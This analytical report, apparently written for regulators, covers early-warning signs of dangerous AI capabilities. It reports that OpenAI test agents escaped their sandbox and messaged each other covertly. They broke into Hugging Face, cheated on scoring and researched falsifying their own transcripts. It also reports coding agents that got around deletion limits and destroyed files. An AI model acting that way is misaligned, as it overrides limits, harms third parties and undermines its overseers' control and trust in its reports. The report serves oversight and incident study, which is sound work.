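
The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the scale now reaches further. But measurement is still difficult, and according to the update's full title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

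### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it doesn't rely on one set of tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places.

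A two-point gap on Epoch AI's index means little because the error ranges are wider than that. In June 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3, with an error range from 158 to 170, and Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0, with almost the same range. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August. The index can therefore distinguish this year's models from last year's, but not always one company's best model from another's. In November, Epoch AI changed its statistics to allow more direct comparisons between models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

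A regulator can follow the trend without knowing who is ahead, but it needs to know which company's model has crossed a threshold. A score in the relevant field is more useful for this than the overall index. For example, GPT-6 Astra led overall and in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering. Leads are also short now. GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months, so a regulator that sees one company cross a threshold should expect others to follow soon.

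The industry trend can also hide what a single company is doing. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun 2024) that the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster. Anthropic's models didn't make a similar shift until late 2025. A regulator that fitted one curve to the whole industry would have missed this second change until Anthropic caught up.

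### Biology: the Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025 Jasper Götting, Pedro Medeiros and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, which measures how well a model can solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Dozens of virologists helped write its 322 questions. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a picture, and lists several statements about it. The model scores only if it selects all the true statements and none of the false ones. This troubleshooting skill is a precursor to making a biological weapon, because without it an amateur with a published recipe would still get stuck when an experiment failed.

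Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model, which had been on sale for less than a week, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted stronger biological safeguards soon afterwards as a precaution. Each said it had not established that its model was dangerous.

| 2025 | Event | Compared with the test's publication |
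|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic warns that its next model may well need stronger safeguards | 2 months before |
| 25 February | OpenAI says its models are close to helping novices create known biological threats | 2 months before |
| Late April | Virology Capabilities Test published | |
| 22 May | Anthropic adopts stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 | 1 month after |
| 17 July | OpenAI does so with ChatGPT agent | 3 months after |

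If the safeguards count as the providers' report, the public benchmark evidence gave a regulator a lead time of one month for Anthropic and almost three for OpenAI. But the February warnings were public too, and the benchmark evidence came about two months after them. Since December 2024, OpenAI had also been publishing its models' results on virology questions from SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test.

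The test was still valuable because it gave a comparison with human experts that neither company controlled, whereas readers of the February warnings had to trust the companies' judgment.

It could also have come much earlier. *Time* magazine reported that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% on the test, already above the experts' average, and that the October version scored 33.6%. A straight line through those two scores reaches about 44% in April 2025, almost exactly o3's score. Two scores from one company are far too few for a trend, so the close match is partly luck. But a regulator with this test in June 2024 would have had a usable signal eight months before the companies' warnings.

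### Cyber: the jump of April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small practice network built by AISI, the British testing institute. Public trends before then gave a regulator some reason to worry, but they did not point to the right date.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours. From there, models would have reached 16 hours in mid-November 2026 at the old doubling time of seven months, or in mid-June at a doubling time of four months. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, together with the warning about measurements above 16 hours, which suggests that the model was already around that level when Anthropic announced it. The date projected from the faster trend was therefore about two months too late, and the date from the slower trend about seven months too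 late.

On 7 April, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a time horizon of 16 hours for Mythos, a month before METR had a similar estimate. Donahue based the prediction on the relationship between general capability scores and time horizons in earlier models. However, the public could not use Mythos, so the scores behind the prediction presumably came from Anthropic.

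Scores on hacking benchmarks had also risen faster than expected. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts made for 2025 and found that most were close, but on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the median forecast was 62% and the best model reached 82%. A regulator could have taken that as a sign that cyber capabilities were advancing faster than forecast. But the top Cybench score could then rise by only another 18 points, which limited how much of a further jump the benchmark could show.

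There is a simple reason why a network takeover might arrive suddenly even if the underlying skills improve smoothly. An attack is a chain of steps, such as finding a flaw, getting in, stealing a password and moving to the next machine. If an attack has ten steps and the model gets only one try at each, its chance of completing the whole chain is the chance of completing one step, multiplied by itself ten times:

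| Success at each step | Success at all ten |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because real attackers can retry and some steps are harder than others. But they suggest that a regulator should watch the individual steps and set its alarm to go off well before any model completes a full attack.

### Forecasts have mostly been too slow

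Forecasters typically expect AI progress a few months later than it arrives. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

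Todd made five formal forecasts in August 2025. Three were within the expected range, and the other two were much too slow. One of those two was for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Todd expected models to score 32% by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but a model got there in April. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

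Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many forecasts assumed a rate between the old one and the new one. People also underestimate gains at low scores. When scores keep doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts have been more accurate over short periods. Among the forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, so they did not underestimate the pace of every change. These results are a reason for a regulator to forecast over short periods, update the forecasts after every major release, and assume the faster of two plausible trends when preparing late would be worse than preparing early.

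### Why computing power is a poor guide

The computing power used for training is an imperfect early sign of a dangerous capability. Large data centres are visible before the models trained in them, which is also why SB 53 and other rules use computing power as a threshold. But AI companies usually keep the true figures secret, and Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. An outsider who assumes that a better model needed more computing power will overestimate the amount used when the improvement came from better methods.

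Overestimates of the computing used to train a model are dangerous because they make its capabilities look harder to reach than they are. If people think a model needed 10^27 operations, they won't worry about a company that can run only 10^25. Capability is only loosely tied to computing. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24. Kimi scored slightly higher on the capability index with less than one eightieth of the estimated computing.

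Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that the company has recommended a lower legal threshold of 10^25 operations since June, and that relying on 10^26 alone left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Even the lower threshold would miss Kimi K2.5 if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

Kaplan discusses another early measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be at that stage, and a regulator could learn from it before anyone benchmarks the finished product. However, it doesn't reflect the effects of the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, and only the provider can measure it on an unreleased model.

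### What the open-weight lag tells a regulator

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its safeguards offer little protection. AISI has found that the leading open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months. Epoch AI's scores show a similar gap. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.1 in April 2026 and its successor, GLM-5.2, in June. GLM-5.1 came less than five months after the first closed model with at least as high a score, and for GLM-5.2 the gap was seven months.

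The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long a regulator has to prepare. If a closed model shows a dangerous capability in January, an open-weight model may have it between May and August, and by then the provider's filters and account bans will no longer help. Before that happens, software companies would need to fix the flaws that such a model can find, and laboratories that sell DNA would need to screen their orders.

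A regulator can test an open-weight model as thoroughly as it likes without the provider's permission. If it finds a dangerous capability, closed models have probably had it for months. This comes too late to warn about the most advanced models, but it is solid evidence against a provider that denies its model has the capability. At current doubling times, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that open-weight models can handle tasks roughly a quarter to half as long as the best closed models can.

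The estimate is an average across many skills, and the gap in virology or hacking could be wider or narrower. It also counts from the day a closed model is released. If the provider had used the model internally for four months first, the real gap would be 8 to 11 months.

### When public scores mislead

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. If test questions leak into the training data, a model can score well by remembering the answers, and a regulator may get a false alarm. For this reason, METR keeps many of its tasks private and tests open-weight models only through hosting companies that keep no record of the tasks. Cheating of the kind METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol also inflates scores, although a model that breaks into its own test has shown a skill that a regulator should care about.

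Weak elicitation makes models look less capable. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecast that by early 2026 AI agents would score 54% on a popular coding test with little elicitation and 87% with the best available. Public testers have less money and time than the provider or a determined attacker, so the scores they get are often closer to the low end.

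Safeguards cause a similar problem, especially in biology. The public could test o3 on virology because it answered the questions. Providers now block many of those questions, so a tester using the public version of a model may be measuring the filter rather than the model's ability. As safeguards improve, testers depend more on providers for access to versions without them. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version without the usual guardrails, but OpenAI supplied it and had the right to review and approve what METR published.

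Public scores are also late. METR published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks after its release, but took eight weeks for GPT-5.2 and eleven for Gemini 3 Pro, based on METR's publication dates and Epoch AI's list of releases. METR skips some models altogether. When horizons double in less than four months, they grow by more than half a doubling during an eleven-week wait. Public scores also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. These include the strongest models, so the public trend runs below the true frontier.

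Finally, a high score may not translate into real work, let alone harm. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are almost level on the capability index, but Fable scored 17 points higher on these tasks. METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how models perform inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

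Models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer automatically. This is a good reason to doubt that a model with a one-week horizon can replace an employee for a week, but it is less reassuring about hacking, because a hacker usually finds out at once whether a stolen password works. Someone growing a virus may wait days for a result and then not know why the experiment failed. The same rise in benchmark scores is therefore stronger evidence of danger in cybersecurity than in biology.

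## Do incident reports give early warning, or only a record of harm?

An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or helped someone cause it. The report comes too late for the first victim, but it can still serve as a warning for everyone else if it reaches the regulator while few people have access to the capability. A near miss, such as an agent escaping from its test environment but finding nothing to attack, can alert the regulator early enough to prevent the first harm as well.

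### From an event to the regulator

A regulator can learn about a dangerous capability from an event only after several steps, and information gets lost at each one. Someone has to notice the event, work out that an AI system was involved and report it. An analyst then has to establish what the event shows about the model.

Victims often don't notice a break-in, because most intruders try to stay hidden. The Bulgarian government announced that attackers had secret access to state networks for five years, according to *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), a weekly digest by the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

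A victim that notices an attack may not be able to tell whether a person or an AI agent carried it out, since a stolen password works equally well for both. The speed and volume of the activity can reveal an agent, but they don't identify the model, which the attacker has good reason to hide.

Then someone has to report the event. A company may fear embarrassment or lawsuits, and a programmer whose AI agent deletes some files will probably restore them without telling anyone. The American state laws require the provider to report, but it may not know what a customer did with its model. Sometimes the public learns what happened from journalists instead. According to Mission Local, AI agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, and the public learned of the link to OpenAI only months later, from Reuters.

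An analyst can learn little about an AI agent's capability from a report that it broke into a company. The agent may have discovered a new flaw in the company's software, or it may have used a password that someone left online. A person may have guided it at every step. The analyst needs detailed logs to find out what happened, and the most useful ones usually belong to the provider.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

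In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated environments without internet access. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to see how much they could do. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and others used an internal research model.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for each other in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

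Some of the test's tasks were mistakenly impossible to solve, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the hidden string for any task. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI (2026) had first said publicly that the agents were after the test's solutions.

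The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | A team at OpenAI, at around this time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym agents; they let the test continue | OpenAI |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory, and shut it down; tests resume on 7 July | OpenAI |
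| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by about the end of the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI system, which it has already reported to law enforcement | The public |
| 19 July | A new alert shows agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

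Hugging Face noticed the attack first, using AI-based monitoring software. OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave weeks earlier but didn't know that they had attacked another company. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that it had already replaced two after the attack. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the hacking only after the FBI had been told, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

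A regulator that read Hugging Face's announcement therefore had five days' warning before OpenAI's. The announcement was independent evidence that some AI system could break into a major technology company, but it didn't show whose system it was. Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using either an open-weight model or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed. Its investigators had lost time because commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs, which they misclassified as a hacking attempt. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run themselves. They found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, so they might eventually have traced the attack without help, but OpenAI made the connection first.

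The near misses gave much more warning. Agents reached the internet more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before it. Most of this was visible only to OpenAI, and probably no American law required a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define a reportable incident exactly as California does, so in those states too, a near miss can qualify only if it involved deceiving the developer. Nobody can establish deception without the details a report is supposed to provide. In July, outsiders couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, METR reported that the agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified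 passages.

Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected or that indicate advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, even if no one is hurt. The takeover of Artifactory would surely have qualified. It is less clear whether a report would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff investigated twice and let testing continue, and OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't realize how significant the agents' messages were. A regulator with a one-paragraph summary might not have done better.

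### What the break-in showed about capability

The agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. At Hugging Face, they went from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Axios reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, a human hacker would have needed weeks. OpenAI acknowledged that the hacking skills AISI had measured in tests carried over to real systems, even when the models couldn't see the source code.

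The agents also achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, because some were willing to risk failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. A benchmark that tests one agent at a time would miss this.

These results may not apply to ordinary attackers. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, so part of the break-in depended on other people's carelessness. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, which few criminals could afford, and had switched off safeguards that apply to its customers. The incident is strong evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do with this research model, but weaker evidence of what someone could do with a ChatGPT subscription.

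Most of the detail also came from OpenAI or with its permission. OpenAI chose which dates METR could study, excluded its own response from the investigation, and could remove non-public information from the report. But METR took no payment, spent six days at the company, and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. Hugging Face's announcement also independently confirms that an AI system carried out a large attack.

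Public authorities began asking questions after the announcements. A coalition of 15 states demanded information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, so the state may still learn who at OpenAI knew what in June.

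### Where else reports come from

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents rely heavily on news. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which groups press reports about the same event under one number (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). In Incident 1697, a former police officer in California used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman and her romantic partners. This is a real abuse of AI, but it involves no new capability, and a regulator would have to sort through many such cases to find the few that involve one.

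The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents that uses AI to write its summaries. Its entry on the July attack, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), appeared four days after Hugging Face's announcement and didn't identify the provider, because nobody outside the two companies knew yet who it was. In August the monitor recorded a news story about a rise in AI incidents as an incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). If that happens often, news coverage of a rise in incidents can itself increase the count.

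Cyber agencies such as the NCSC have narrower coverage but learn more about each case. Victims ask them for help, so their investigators can study the victim's logs and see which flaws the attacker used. An analyst needs this evidence to judge capability. But people don't report non-cyber threats to these agencies, such as a model that helps someone to grow a virus.

Social media can reveal events that never make the news. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for AI systems secretly pursuing goals that their users or makers didn't want, along with related misbehaviour. The study's software searched X for posts containing both AI terms and words associated with scheming, and kept only those with an image or a link to a shared conversation, so that there would be a transcript to check. After an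 initial screening, it scored the evidence in each post out of nine, kept those scoring five or more, and merged reports of the same event.

Researchers collected more than 183,000 transcripts and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. None was catastrophic, but in some, coding agents got around restrictions on deleting files and destroyed important ones. The centre's Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds, counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

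This method needs no cooperation from providers and could work within minutes of a post. But it reveals much more about what models tend to do than about how capable they are. For example, a model needs little skill to delete a user's files against instructions. The method also misses anything that users don't see or don't post, which would include most successful deception and nearly all deliberate crime. I would rely on it to learn whether agents follow instructions, but it is a poor source on whether they can take over a network.

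### Finding a signal in noisy reports

Drug regulators have long had to find real dangers among large numbers of unreliable reports. Many suspected side effects are coincidences, and the reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. Regulators often use the proportional reporting ratio to check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug.

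Suppose a regulator has received these reports:

| | Liver injury | Other side effects | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury makes up 6% of the reports about the new drug and 2% of the reports about other drugs, so the ratio is

(12 / 200) ÷ (2,000 / 100,000) = 3

Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis proposed in 2001 that a regulator should look for at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes a fluke unlikely. The new drug meets all three conditions. If liver injury were as common among its reports as among the others, there would be about four cases instead of twelve. This gives the regulator a reason to investigate whether the drug damages the liver, though it doesn't prove that it does.

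Calculating the ratio requires the total number of reports about each drug, but not the number of patients. If twice as many people take the new drug, both kinds of report should roughly double and the ratio will stay the same. The ratio can mislead if doctors become especially alert to one side effect, as may have happened with Pradaxa and bleeding.

To use the ratio for AI, a regulator could replace the drug with a model and liver injury with unauthorised access to a network. It would need to know which model each report was about and have many reports of ordinary failures for comparison. AI incident data usually lack both. Hugging Face couldn't identify the model that attacked it, and newspapers seldom report ordinary failures, such as a chatbot making a mistake in a spreadsheet. Even if the reports are good, a provider may replace a model before enough reports about it accumulate.

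Shaffer Shane and colleagues made a rough correction for the growth in online discussion. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over their study period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so incidents per post rose about 2.9-fold. More discussion doesn't explain the whole increase. But they didn't know how many agents people were running. If that number tripled between October and March, incidents could have risen just as much without any change in the models' behaviour. The jump in July is even harder to interpret, because the news about Hugging Face may have prompted more people to post about their own agents.

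Most incidents are never reported, even in medicine. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated the share of side effects that went unreported. The median was 94%, or about sixteen unreported cases for every reported one. In studies of serious side effects of particular drugs, the median was still 85%. A similar study of AI would need a fuller record of incidents to compare with the reports, and providers hold most of the logs that could supply it.

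A low reporting rate is tolerable if it stays constant, because the count will still go up when harm does. An unnoticed change in the rate is much worse. If doctors began reporting 12% of side effects instead of 6%, the number of reports would double even though patients were no worse off.

### Britain's November attacks

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He added that there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry that forced services offline the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

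If November had more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, as claimed, it had more than six times the monthly average for that period. But without the counts, it is hard to judge how significant the increase was. The claim would be true if there had been ten attacks in the previous six months and eleven in November. "AI-assisted" could also mean anything from a chatbot writing a phishing email to an agent carrying out the whole attack.

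A sharp rise could come from a new capability, from more attackers using an existing one, or from defenders getting better at recognising AI. Each would leave different evidence:

| What to check | New capability | Wider use | Better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers exploit | New or much harder ones | Mostly familiar ones | Same as before |
| Victims | Well-defended networks begin to fall | Mostly organisations with weak defences | Same as before |
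| Total attacks, with or without AI | May rise | Rise, unless AI replaces manual attacks | Stay about the same |
| Older cases, re-examined with current methods | Few turn out to involve AI | Few turn out to involve AI | Many turn out to involve AI |

The NCSC's account fits wider use best. In a post that Whitehouse quotes, the agency described agents rapidly searching organisations' internet-facing systems for weaknesses and trying to exploit them. None of the weaknesses was new, and the agents used common tools, but attackers could now work quickly, persistently and at low cost, using open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Two weeks earlier, Whitehouse had described the flaws that such agents were finding as "low sophistication and well understood".

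Better detection may explain part of the rise, since investigators who have read about AI agents will look for them. It can't easily explain the outages, because a ministry would notice its services going down whatever the cause.

Wider use is still dangerous, because an organisation once too unimportant for a skilled hacker's time may now face an agent that keeps trying all night. But wider use is late evidence of what the best models can do. Open-weight models lag the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, so an attacker using a current open-weight model in November had roughly the capability that the leading closed models had between April and July. A single incident, the Hugging Face break-in, had already shown a more advanced capability in July.

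The NCSC could make its figures far more informative by publishing monthly counts under a fixed definition, alongside the total number of attacks, and by naming the model wherever the evidence identifies it. A regulator could then check whether a rise followed the release of a particular model, and ask that model's provider about it.

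## When do researchers and insiders raise the alarm, and does it reach the regulator?

People often find out what a model can do before it harms anyone. Outside researchers use the public version, so they can't find anything until the model is released. Evaluators, the specialists a provider brings in to test a model, may see it earlier and with its safeguards off, but they work under confidentiality terms. Employees can learn of a capability as soon as the company does, but they risk the most by talking about it.

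### Researchers with public access

A researcher who finds a problem with a model usually reports it to the company as a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as anything that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not it has harmed anyone. In coordinated flaw disclosure, a practice from computer security, the researcher tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes.

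This works less well for dangerous capabilities. Many flaw reports describe jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. If a jailbroken model gives wrong instructions for growing a virus, its safeguards have failed but it may not be dangerous. If the instructions are right, the company can block that prompt, but the knowledge is still in the model. A regulator needs to know whether the instructions are right, and it may take a virologist to tell.

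Most of these reports also go no further than the company. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and there was little evidence that companies passed reports to competitors whose models might share the flaw. The team built a form that can send one report to many companies, security agencies and databases. The form does not prepare reports for regulators such as the AI Office, although some of the recipients can forward them.

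Regulators accept some reports directly. The AI Office now has a public complaint tool and a separate process for companies that build on a provider's model, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act* (2026). California's SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. But a complaint presumably alleges that someone broke a rule, and California's form is for incidents, so neither is well suited to a researcher who has found a dangerous capability but no violation or incident.

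### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbours

Researchers may also decide that testing a model isn't worth the trouble. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of the work that reveals serious flaws. A company could close a researcher's account without explanation, or sue. The team knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

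In response, some researchers chose milder topics or shared their results only with friends. Others preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account. As a result, a regulator hears fewer warnings about closed models, which are the strongest. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so it leaves out anyone the rules deterred entirely. It is also from early 2024, and companies have changed their policies since. OpenAI widened its protections after reading a draft of the paper.

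The paper proposes that companies make two promises. In a legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue researchers under computer-hacking or copyright law if they follow its disclosure rules. In a technical safe harbour, it agrees not to penalise researchers' accounts, and offers an appeal if it penalises one by mistake. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance, and the company should not be the sole judge of who acted in good faith. The protection depends on what people did, so a criminal gains little by claiming to be a researcher.

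Neither promise protects anyone from prosecution. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main computer-hacking law. HackerOne (2026), which runs schemes that reward people for finding software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, but it covers only the companies that adopt it. A safe harbour also doesn't switch off a model's filters, so a virologist with full legal protection may still get only refusals.

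Under the usual rules, researchers keep the details to themselves for about 90 days after telling the company. At the pace METR last measured, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by more than 75% in that time. A regulator that learns of the problem from the published paper finds out about three months after the company. An exception for confidential reports to regulators would remove this delay without revealing the details to attackers.

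### Grok's images

Outside evidence can reach regulators quickly when the harm is easy to see. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so several people were able to count them.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the research group AI Forensics, covers about 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, according to Google's Gemini model. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or roughly 160,000 in the day, as Bloomberg reported in *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

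Larger estimates followed on 22 January. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) put the total at 4.4 million images in nine days. At least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women, or about 200,000 a day, which is reasonably close to Oh's figure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 65% of a sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and extrapolated to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center's share is higher partly because it also counted men and children.

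| Date in 2026 | Official action | Days since 25 December |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X | 11 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 18 |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | 32 |
| 3 February | Britain's data protection regulator opens an investigation | 40 |

It is hard to credit any single study with Ofcom's response. AI Forensics published its findings on 5 January, the day Ofcom contacted X, and Ofcom (2026) referred only to "deeply concerning reports". The largest estimates came ten days after Ofcom had opened its formal investigation. The studies did establish the scale of the problem without X's help. Ofcom gave X four days to explain itself, whereas Volkswagen's regulators, who also had good outside measurements, waited sixteen months for an admission.

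The outside measurements remained useful after X announced new safeguards. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% on X by 13–14 January, but that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit ones. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in certain cases, such as when they search the web or let users share content with each other.

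Grok was an unusually easy case because its outputs were public and anyone could recognise a photograph altered to undress someone. A model that helps someone grow a virus does so in a private conversation. The regulators were also responding to harm that had already happened, so their speed is weak evidence of how they would treat a warning.

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

Private flaw disclosure gives a company time to repair its product. With a dangerous capability, the people who most need time may be the ones who run power grids or sell synthetic DNA. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, designed a system for warning them, after interviewing 66 experts. ("Dual-use" means that a capability can serve both attackers and defenders.) It would work like this:

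1. A finder sees evidence of a dangerous capability. The finder could be the provider, a contracted evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder tells the provider and a coordinator, preferably a government office, through a secure channel with legal protection.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and sends the important ones to the agency responsible for that kind of risk.
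4. The agency checks the finding, using the government's own testing capacity, and alerts more senior officials if necessary.
5. Defenders act before the news is public. The provider might tighten security around the model, while other agencies use it to find and fix flaws in vital systems.

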